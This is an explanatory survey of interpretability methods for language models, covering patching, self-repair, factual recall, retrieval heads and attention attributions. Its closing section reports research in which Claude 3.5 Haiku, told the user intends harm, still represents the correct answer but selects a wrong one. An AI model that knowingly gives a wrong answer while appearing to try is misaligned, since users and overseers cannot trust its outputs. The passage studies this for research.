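Patching can run in either direction. Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, and copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on the clean values they replace. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (which score other models' outputs), calls these two modes sufficiency and necessity.

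Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there fires only if it receives both words. Corrupting the head breaks the answer. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring the answer back, because "Peace" is still corrupted. A map based only on restoring would omit the head, although the model can't give the answer without it.

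Restoring a value can leave the output unchanged even when that value holds relevant information, as the Nobel example shows. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, therefore goes too far in stating that the relevant information was elsewhere in such cases. The opposite problem occurs when either of two heads can supply the answer on its own, because corrupting one then has no effect. Testing by both restoring and corrupting takes little extra work and catches many of these cases.

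### The output measure and the number of layers

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability. A head that raises the scores of all names equally can change the probability of "Mary" without changing the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John". Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides components that work against the answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name in the IOI task. In the corrupted runs, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring such a head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Probability detected only one of these heads, while the logit difference detected both.

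Probability also exaggerates effects in the middle of its range. With only two candidate names, a fall in the logit difference from 8 to 6 lowers the probability of the right one from 0.9997 to 0.9975, but an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. The logit difference, however, depends on which wrong answer is chosen. Recording the two logits separately shows whether the logit for "Mary" fell or the one for "John" rose.

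Patching several layers at once usually shows a larger effect than patching one. For three window sizes in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or patching them together may keep corrupted information from getting back in. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using a window only when the single-layer effects are small. A result from a window applies to all its layers together, so a map shouldn't show it as an edge in the middle layer.

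### When either of two heads can deliver the answer

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4, and two heads can each carry the name to the final position.

| Edges cut | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| "Mary" to "to" in head A | 4 |
| "Mary" to "to" in head B | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

Someone who cuts one edge at a time would conclude that neither matters and delete both lines, although the two edges together account for the whole difference. A null result from one cut is therefore not evidence that the edge has no influence. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the same point about removing whole heads in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, and add that importance then depends on which other components are present.

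Restoring may help, depending on how the redundancy works. If both heads deliver the name in a normal run and a later layer needs only one copy, restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the difference back to 4. But if B delivers the name only when A fails, its output in the normal run doesn't contain the name, so restoring it has no effect. Testing B then requires cutting A first.

Cutting the edge in all heads and layers at once covers both cases, because A and B connect the same two positions. This doesn't help if the prompt contains the answer twice, because the model can use the other copy. Testing every pair of heads is possible in GPT-2 small, which has 10,296 pairs, but soon becomes impractical in larger models.

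### Self-repair in real models

Real models compensate for cuts, though usually only in part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single layers from a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention layer, they measured the direct effect on the top token's logit, holding everything else fixed, and compared it with the actual change after removing the layer. The actual change was usually smaller, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, which would be expected to make it larger.

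In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the model compensated for about 70% of the loss. Some of this came from another attention layer contributing more, and the rest from late MLP layers that normally push the top token down but did so less after the cut. For cuts at layer 23 of 32, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. An edge with a direct effect of 1 logit might show an effect of only 0.3 logits when cut, an effect Heimersheim and Nanda consider large enough to notice in most cases.

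Compensation is less consistent when a single head is removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on ordinary text, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the right token scored higher without the head.

Part of this compensation is an arithmetic result of layer normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length before calculating the final scores. Removing a head's output often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the rest of the vector ends up larger. By a rough estimate, this alone offset about 30% of a head's direct effect.

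*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the IOI task, the best-known case, removing the three main name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper's method for finding backups measures each head's effect with the main heads present and with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This avoids testing every pair but requires identifying the main heads first.

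In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that such components are dormant. They studied how four models judge statements true or false by gradually changing the one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict from their normal value to their value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then switch on. The responses of 52 of those 68 opposed the main signal. On this account, a cut releases opposition that was already present.

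Seven of the ten testable IOI heads in GPT-2 small behaved the same way. This is good evidence that opposition explains much of self-repair, but it is less convincing as the only explanation, since three of those heads didn't fit and the components in the other four models were ones whose output favours or suppresses words for "true" and "false". Whether self-repair comes from a backup or from released opposition matters for interpreting a null result, because only a backup means that the information has a second route to the output.

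Components seem to oppose each other often, even when nothing is cut. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. GPT-2 showed no such pattern, so measurements of self-repair in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to models such as Llama 3.

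The response also depends on the type of cut. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing retrieval heads completely with removing only their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads contributed more after the complete removal but not after the narrower cut. McGrath and colleagues' 70% figure comes from removing whole layers, so it shouldn't be used to correct the result of knocking out one edge.

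### Damage that looks like influence

An intervention can also have a large effect even if the edge carried nothing useful. Some interventions create internal states that the model never learned to handle, and it may perform badly as a result.

Setting a value to zero is the most common cause. Ahmad and colleagues place every intervention on a scale where +1 is the normal value and −1 is the value on the opposite prompt. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, zero lies at −2 on this scale, so zeroing the neuron pushes the signal past its opposite instead of removing it. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which zeroing a head in the last attention layer of a small model could raise the correct token's score, even though the head had supported that token. Only layer normalisation could have caused this. They suggest avoiding zeros, holding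 the normalisation fixed, or using path patching.

Masked knockouts are milder, since the weights still add up to 1, but a head forced to read from "store" may move a vector that it normally wouldn't. To check whether an effect comes from losing information or from damage caused by the cut, one can block other edges into the same position, in the same layers and heads and with similar attention weights. If cutting the edge from "Mary" lowers the logit difference by 3 and cutting each of twenty random control edges lowers it by 0.1 to 0.5, the effect is specific to "Mary". If the control cuts lower it by 2 or more, the drop is probably caused by the cutting itself. The control edges should also move vectors of similar length, because almost any edge would look important compared with one from an attention sink, which usually moves a very short vector. A short prompt may have few edges that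 match in both attention weight and vector length, in which case one has to use the closest matches.

As a related control, *Deneb-Vritra* blocks other kinds of edges in the same layers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. Their method scored 0.94 at ranking the backup heads when they removed the real name movers, but 0.40 when they removed these matched sets instead, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

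Replacing the vector an edge carries often gives better evidence than cutting the edge. The experimenter keeps the attention weight but swaps in the vector from the same prompt with "Alice" in place of "Mary". If the model then starts to answer "Alice", the edge almost certainly carries the name, because disrupting the model could easily lower the score of "Mary" but is unlikely to raise the score of "Alice" in particular.

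One replacement is not enough, however. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement values from 15 other prompts for each cut, because individual draws gave very different results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise average over many alternatives, keeping the prompt fixed, when they explain a single output. In the RIFT experiment, two replacements for the same token agreed only moderately. The spread across draws should be reported with the average, since an average effect of 1 means little if single draws range from −2 to 4.

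With these results, one can decide whether the line belongs on the map.

| Replacing "Mary" | Cutting the edge | Cutting control edges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large effect | Small effect | The edge carries information about "Mary" that this output needs |
| Large effect | Little effect | Little effect | Another route carries it, or the model compensates; cut more layers, then several edges together |
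| Large effect | Large effect | Large effect | The cuts cause damage; try a matched replacement |
| Little effect | Large effect | Small effect | The position matters for something other than the name, or the redistributed weight causes the change |

The first row supports the line only for this prompt, this pair of names and the layers that were cut. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't extend beyond the prompts tested, so any general claim about what the head does requires repeating the test on many other sentences.

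## Tracing how a model retrieves a fact

The prompt about Mary and John contains its answer, so a line on the map can start from that word, but many prompts don't contain their answer. A model that completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" has to get "Apple" from its weights, so no line can start from the answer. An influence map can still show part of this process, but an important part of it produces no lines on the map.

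*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, gives the standard account. They studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. In their account, early MLP layers first add information about the subject to the vector at its last word, "Music". Information about the relation, here ownership, then moves to the final position, "by". Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the answer from the subject's vector.

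### What happens at the subject's last word

Because of the causal mask, "Music" is the only position within the subject that can attend to the whole name. To see what the model adds there, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector after each layer and looked at the top tokens. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, these included "Jr", "era" and "Clarence" at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, and "NHL", "Hockey" and "Canucks" by layer 40.

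Across all prompts, they counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's input vectors in GPT-2 XL. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

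The measure is loose because each subject's list contains more than 1,000 tokens and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. Zeroing ten layers can also damage the model in other ways. Still, the large gap between the MLP and attention results is reasonable evidence that the MLPs supply most of this information.

Any information an MLP layer adds about Beats Music stays at the token "Music", so no line between tokens can show it. The map may show a line from "Beats" to "Music", which carries the first half of the name, and later a line from "Music" to "by". It doesn't show the step between them, where the model goes from the name to a set of facts about the company. The LM Transparency Tool shows more of this step because it also draws MLP layers and lists the tokens they promote.

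### What reaches the final position

Geva and colleagues then used attention knockout to find when information reaches the last word of the prompt. They blocked that word's attention to earlier words in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject, which they treat as expressing the relation, lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. Most of the subject's effect came from its last word, since blocking only its other words usually left the prediction unchanged.

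A good map of the example should therefore show a line from "owned" to "by" in the lower layers and one from "Music" to "by" higher up. It may not show a single decisive line for the relation. When the experimenters blocked the relation in one layer of GPT-2 XL, the answer's probability hardly changed, so several layers probably transfer the relation.

The line from "Music" often carries the answer, although its label suggests that a head fetched the word itself or the company's name. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts and 77% of the GPT-J prompts, the right answer was the logit lens's top token for at least one attention layer's output at the final position. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average for these prompts. The heads were evidently selecting one attribute from many, which a thick line labelled "Music" doesn't show. Applying the logit lens to the vector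 that the line carries is a simple way to look for this selection.

Some of the knowledge may be stored in the attention heads themselves. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV circuit maps a token of the subject directly to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". This weakens the common view that MLP layers store the facts and attention only moves them.

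Knockouts on such prompts also need care with the first token, which in the example is "Beats", part of the subject. The 60% drop shrank to 40% when the final position could still attend to the first token. But when it could attend only to the first token, no attention layer ever produced the answer. The extra drop therefore probably came from removing an attention sink, so it is safer not to block attention to the first token.

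With the whole subject blocked, attention layers in GPT-2 XL still extracted the right answer in 30% of prompts. Information about the subject may have reached a word such as "owned" in an earlier layer, or the relation alone may have made the answer easy to predict.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had already identified the subject's last word as important, using activation patching with noise, which they call causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add noise to the subject's input vectors, then restore one internal vector at a time and record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

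The result is a grid with one cell for every token and layer. It has no lines, so it can show activity at "Needle" that a token-to-token map would leave out, but it doesn't show where the information goes next.

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. At the final token, attention mattered more.

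Meng and colleagues also found that restoring vectors in the lowest layers lost its effect when they held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values made no comparable difference, so the benefit of a clean early vector depends on the MLP layers that process it.

This suggests that, for these prompts, the vector at the subject's last token carries enough information to restore much of the answer's probability, and that MLP layers help produce that information. How much the MLP layers contribute is less certain, because their peak was barely noticeable in Zhang and Nanda's test with matched replacements. The grid also does not show that layer 15 stores the fact, since the residual stream there contains everything that earlier layers have added.

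Meng and colleagues did propose that middle MLP layers store facts, and they tested this by changing the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP layer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k is the activity inside the MLP at the subject's last token. The new value v is an output, found by optimisation, that makes the model give a chosen answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

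W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the edit uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 edits, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Editing where tracing did not find the fact

If ROME works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best at the layers where causal tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, which the usual methods edit. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how much an edit there raised the probability of the new answer.

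At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But that can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, even when they made the editing task as similar to causal tracing as they could.

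They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. A successful edit therefore shows that the changed weights are enough to produce the new answer, but it is weak evidence that the old fact was stored in those weights. Similarly, tracing can correctly identify which vectors carry information about the subject without helping to choose a layer to edit.

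### The account in newer models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old and small by current standards. More recent work mostly supports the general account, with its focus on the subject's last word and the final position, but gives less support to the idea that each fact is stored in particular MLP layers.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still describes this outline as the accepted picture. The main refinement it reports is that several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the final position, each contribute part of the answer, and the parts add up. Suppose the vector from "Music" adds 2 to the scores of "Apple" and "headphones", and the vector from "owned" adds 2 to the scores of "Apple" and "Sony". "Apple" gets the highest score, 4, although neither vector singles it out. Cutting either line would leave "Apple" tied with another word,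 so it would be wrong to label either one as the line that retrieved the fact.

Popovič and Färber measured how much information about the relation arrives through the subject's edges. They trained simple classifiers to choose between five relations, using the vectors that attention heads add just before the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the heads' complete outputs gave 91% accuracy. The part that came from the subject's last token gave 65%, which means that much of the information arrives from other positions. However, a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, and they note that their scores explain the classifier's decisions, not the model's.

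The most direct replication is by Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. They ran causal tracing on 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The subject's last token mattered in all the model families. In most GPT and Llama models, the largest early effects at that token came from MLP layers, but in Qwen 2.5 and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had large effects too.

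Next, they restored the vector at the subject's last token but held one component at its corrupted value, much as Meng and colleagues did. For each type of component, they chose the layer where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention held at corrupted value | MLP held at corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
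| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLP layers matter most in all four models. But when Choe and colleagues instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, early attention was important in most Qwen models. They trust this result more because information can get around a cut in one attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in attention.

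That seems too strong. Zeroing the early attention layers at "Music" also prevents this position from reading "Beats", so the model may fail only because it lacks the information needed to identify the subject. The results also don't divide neatly by model family, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 depended on early attention while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 depended on early MLP layers. Whatever the explanation, a map of factual recall should include the edges into the subject's last word as well as those into the final position.

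*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) more directly challenges the idea that a fact is stored in one place. It uses patching to find sequences of layers that can compute an attribute of a subject. These sequences often skip layers, and several can work equally well for the same fact. This fits the finding that edits succeed at so many layers. The paper does not establish whether a model uses the deeper alternatives in a normal run or only when an experimenter forces it to.

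Another revision concerns the final position, where a vector can contain either the answer or a request that directs later layers to the answer. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to separate the two in Qwen 2.5 3B with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They took the difference between the final vectors for Kenya and for a country on another continent, then removed the part that tracked the continent. The remainder was a candidate for the request. Reversing it changed both the answer and the information about the continent in later layers, while that information was still forming.

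This order may not hold generally. In related tests with two countries in each prompt, the two kinds of information partly overlapped in Gemma's middle layers, and Llama had no sustained range of layers in which changing the request had an effect. Wei and colleagues also defined the continents from only six countries. Still, distinguishing the two kinds of information helps when reading a map, because a line from "Kenya" to the final position looks the same whether it carries "Africa" or a request to look up Kenya's continent.

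### Facts given in the prompt

Now suppose the prompt is "Sony has bought Beats Music. Beats Music is owned by". The model can find "Sony" in the text and copy it. Influence maps suit this kind of retrieval much better because the answer is a token in the prompt, the model has to copy it from one position to another, and the line's label shows what it copied.

Copying an answer from the prompt is also easier to test than recalling a stored fact. If the line from "Sony" is right, replacing "Sony" with "Nokia" should change the answer to "Nokia". When the model recalls a stored answer such as "Apple", that word isn't in the prompt, so the experimenter can change only the subject or the relation. RIFT found a jump from the answer word to the final position, usually at the same layer. This may be the same kind of copying, but Jin and colleagues did not test it by intervention.

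Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified attention heads that do this copying and called them retrieval heads. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. As the model wrote its answer, they checked each head at every token. A head scored a hit if the token it attended to most was in the needle and was the same token the model was writing. Its retrieval score is

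number of different needle tokens with a hit / number of tokens in the needle

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. Any head with an average of at least 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

Only 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold in the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models tested, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero. Further training on longer texts or conversations left the pattern of scores largely unchanged. Some heads were active in every test, including 12 in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B. Others copied only certain words in certain texts, so a map of one prompt will miss some of them.

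The score only measures where the heads attended, so the causal evidence comes from disabling them. Disabling the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. In one example, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, but the model without its retrieval heads fluently recommended going to the beach. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B by up to 23%, while disabling random heads had no significant effect.

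Wu and colleagues also gave Mistral questions from three benchmarks and required it to answer without written reasoning. Disabling retrieval heads then made little difference, which they attribute to the model relying on stored knowledge. This is the main evidence that the two kinds of retrieval use different parts of the model, but the test is imperfect because one of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of math word problems whose numbers are in the prompt. Disabling the same heads on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" would be a better test.

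Retrieval heads also help diagnose errors. When an intact model made up an answer instead of finding the needle, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When it gave the wrong passage, they were active but attended to the wrong place. A map of these few heads can thus distinguish the two errors, while a map averaged over all heads would probably hide the difference.

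The finding has held up well in newer models. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) disabled the top 5% of retrieval heads (58 heads) in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes text and images, and retrieval failed severely for both. The heads detected in texts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens overlapped only partly. Even so, disabling those found at 8,000 tokens reduced text retrieval to 9.1% and image retrieval to zero at 100,000 tokens and above.

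The 5% share of retrieval heads can vary with head size and training. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters and different head sizes. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as models with more, narrower heads, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the total. In the version with 128 numbers per head, further training raised the average count from 4 to 7, which is an increase from 4.2% to 7.3% of the heads in its full-attention layers.

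The scoring method also gives no credit to a head that reads the right phrase if the answer uses different tokens, as when the text calls the buyer "the maker of the PlayStation" and the model answers "Sony". *DySCO* (2026) instead selects heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the relevant part of the text. This should catch heads that find relevant text without copying it, though a large attention weight is weaker evidence of copying than a match with the output.

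### When the prompt and the weights disagree

A prompt that claims Sony owns Beats Music puts the two kinds of retrieval in conflict. Attention-based models usually repeat the prompt's claim. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), nine of them repeated a false fact from a 31-line prompt 91% of the time on average, compared with 53% for five state-space models, which have no attention heads. Even on facts they had shown they could recall, the attention models repeated the falsehood at least 93.5% of the time.

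Influence lines are harder to interpret when the prompt contains the true answer. If the text says that Apple owns Beats Music and the model answers "Apple", the model may have given the same answer without the text, even if a thick line runs from "Apple". Replacing "Apple" with "Sony" shows only that the text can override the weights, so the experimenter should also delete the sentence. If the answer stays "Apple", the model didn't need the text, and the line shows at most one of two sources that could each have produced the answer.

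Heads can be misidentified for the same reason. Earlier work had described certain heads in GPT-2 and Pythia as helping the model output a recalled fact rather than a false statement from the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) repeated the experiment with true statements instead of false ones. If the heads promoted facts, scaling up their attention should have kept the answers factual. Instead, the share of factual answers steadily fell, and at the strongest setting Pythia often produced "the" or "also". The heads seem to suppress whatever the prompt has just stated, and they had appeared to promote facts only because the statements in the original prompts were all false.

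## Explaining why a head attended where it did

Interventions can show that a model used an edge, but not why a head attended to that position. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" when a prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A map of this answer may show a thick line from the "B" in the list to the final position. The line can be accurate, but it doesn't show how the model chose "B" over "A" and "C", which it had to do before it could copy the letter.

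### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem with their attribution graphs. To build these graphs, they split the vector at each position into features, which are directions that each represent one recognisable concept, such as "correct answer". Researchers find features by training a second network, called a sparse dictionary, to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Features and tokens are the graph's nodes, and each edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another in a later layer.

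To calculate the edges, the researchers run the model on the prompt, record its attention weights and treat them as constants. This makes the effect of attention linear, so the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from its sources. The edges therefore show what the heads moved, given where they attended, but not why they attended there.

For the question about World War II, the graph had a direct edge from "B" features at the "B" token to the score for "B", but it didn't show why a head attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues concede in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) that this omission makes such graphs useless for many prompts, and they propose a way to add the missing information.

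### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the dot product of a query at the destination position and a key at the source position. The query and key are each linear functions of the residual stream at their own position, so the score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each residual vector when the other is held fixed. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of a destination feature and a source feature. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

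*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula in full. In simpler notation, it is

score = (1/√d) × [Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) + bias terms]

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the destination and bⱼ that of feature j at the source. The vectors qᵢ and kⱼ are the directions of those features after multiplication by the query and key matrices, and d is the number of entries in a key. The bias terms pair a constant on one side with a feature or a constant on the other. Kamath and colleagues also include error terms for the part of each vector that the features do not reconstruct.

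Suppose a head at the end of the multiple-choice prompt compares the three years (the numbers are again invented). At the destination, a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2, and the bias counts as 1. At "1945", the activation of the feature "correct answer" is 3 and that of "year" is 2. At "1776" and "1865", the activation of "year" is also 2, but that of "correct answer" is 0.

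| Destination | Source | Strength of the pair | Term at "1945" | Term at each other year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer comes next | Correct answer | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Answer comes next | Year | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bias | Correct answer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bias | Year | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total score | | | 3.8 | 0.2 |

If the head can attend only to these three positions, the softmax gives "1945" a weight of about 0.95. An attention map would show only this weight. The table also shows that most of the score comes from the match between "answer comes next" and "correct answer".

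The two rows for "year" do not affect the choice between the years, because the softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score. If the pair "answer comes next" and "year" had a strength of 2 instead of 0.1, its term would be 8, easily the largest in the table, but the three weights would not change. (In a real prompt, such a term could still favour the years over other words.) It is therefore better to compare the terms at the chosen position with those at its competitors than to look for the largest term.

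Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size. Their method calculates the terms at every position, including negative ones that push attention away, but they acknowledge that a person still has to search through them to find which ones determined where the head attended.

That search can be long because, with 100 active features on each side, a single score has 10,000 terms, and several may matter independently. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". The relevant heads matched "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and separately matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle on both sides. The bias also favoured names in general. A label such as "matches the previous 'Mary'" would describe only part of why the heads attended to "Sue".

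In many models, features don't account for the whole score, because rotary position embeddings change the query-key product according to the positions of the two tokens, and this positional information isn't in the residual stream. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) adds that a head can attend to a token because of some features and copy information from others. In the multiple-choice example, the head might find the right position using the "correct answer" feature but copy the letter "B".

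Some methods avoid feature dictionaries. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A head gives a high score when a query and a key align within those parts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) also look for the reasons behind each head's attention, one prompt at a time.

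### Finding the heads behind an edge

A QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions, so researchers also need to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, which is the amount that one head contributes to an edge in the attribution graph:

loading = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) × attention weight

Here, aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, and vₛ and vₜ are their directions. V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The part in brackets measures how strongly the head converts the source feature into the target feature.

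For example, suppose the activations are 2 and 1. Head A has an attention weight of 0.8 and a bracketed term of 0.1, while head B has an attention weight of 0.2 and a bracketed term of 1.5. Their loadings are 0.16 and 0.6, so head B contributes almost four times as much to this edge despite its smaller attention weight. Unlike attention weight or vector length, the loading counts only the part of the moved vector that points towards the target feature.

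The calculation is practical only if an edge spans a single layer. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information can pass through any of them or skip them all, which gives 33 options per layer and about 39 million possible paths over five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a dictionary for the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

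### Testing the explanation

A QK attribution is calculated from the model, but its features' labels are someone's interpretation of the texts that activate those features. Kamath and colleagues therefore tested several explanations by steering (strengthening or weakening a feature inside the model).

One test used the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carried the name seemed to attend to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where these heads computed attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Since the intervention changed only the scores and not the content the heads could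 copy from "Sally", this is strong evidence that they attended there because "Sally" was the name of an aunt or uncle.

Kamath and colleagues had to steer a large number of heads for such a simple task. They suspect this is because of self-repair, where later heads start attending to "Sally" when the steered heads stop. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

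#### The multiple-choice question

For the question about World War II, a fairly small group of heads carried the edges from option B. The bias made these heads generally attend to "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also strengthened them on A or C. They report that the changes in Haiku's answer confirmed the mechanism.

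The explanation now goes one step further back, from "B" to "correct answer", but not to the beginning. The graph suggests that "correct answer" comes from features representing 1945 as the end of the war and features representing the end of the war in the question. Because of error terms, the graph doesn't show how that information moved between the tokens.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tested the mechanism on 129 questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the prompt also said that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option, so Haiku apparently still represented it as correct, but the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option.

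In the QK attributions, the refusal feature at the destination had a strong negative interaction with "harm detection" features on the options, 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. It had almost no interaction with "correct answer", so there was little sign that it suppressed that feature. Weakening the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well.

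The evidence for the other half of the pair is weaker. If "harm detection" pushes attention away from the right option, weakening that feature there should restore the right answer, but doing so didn't work consistently. Strengthening the feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that many features may carry information about harm, and they present the study as preliminary.

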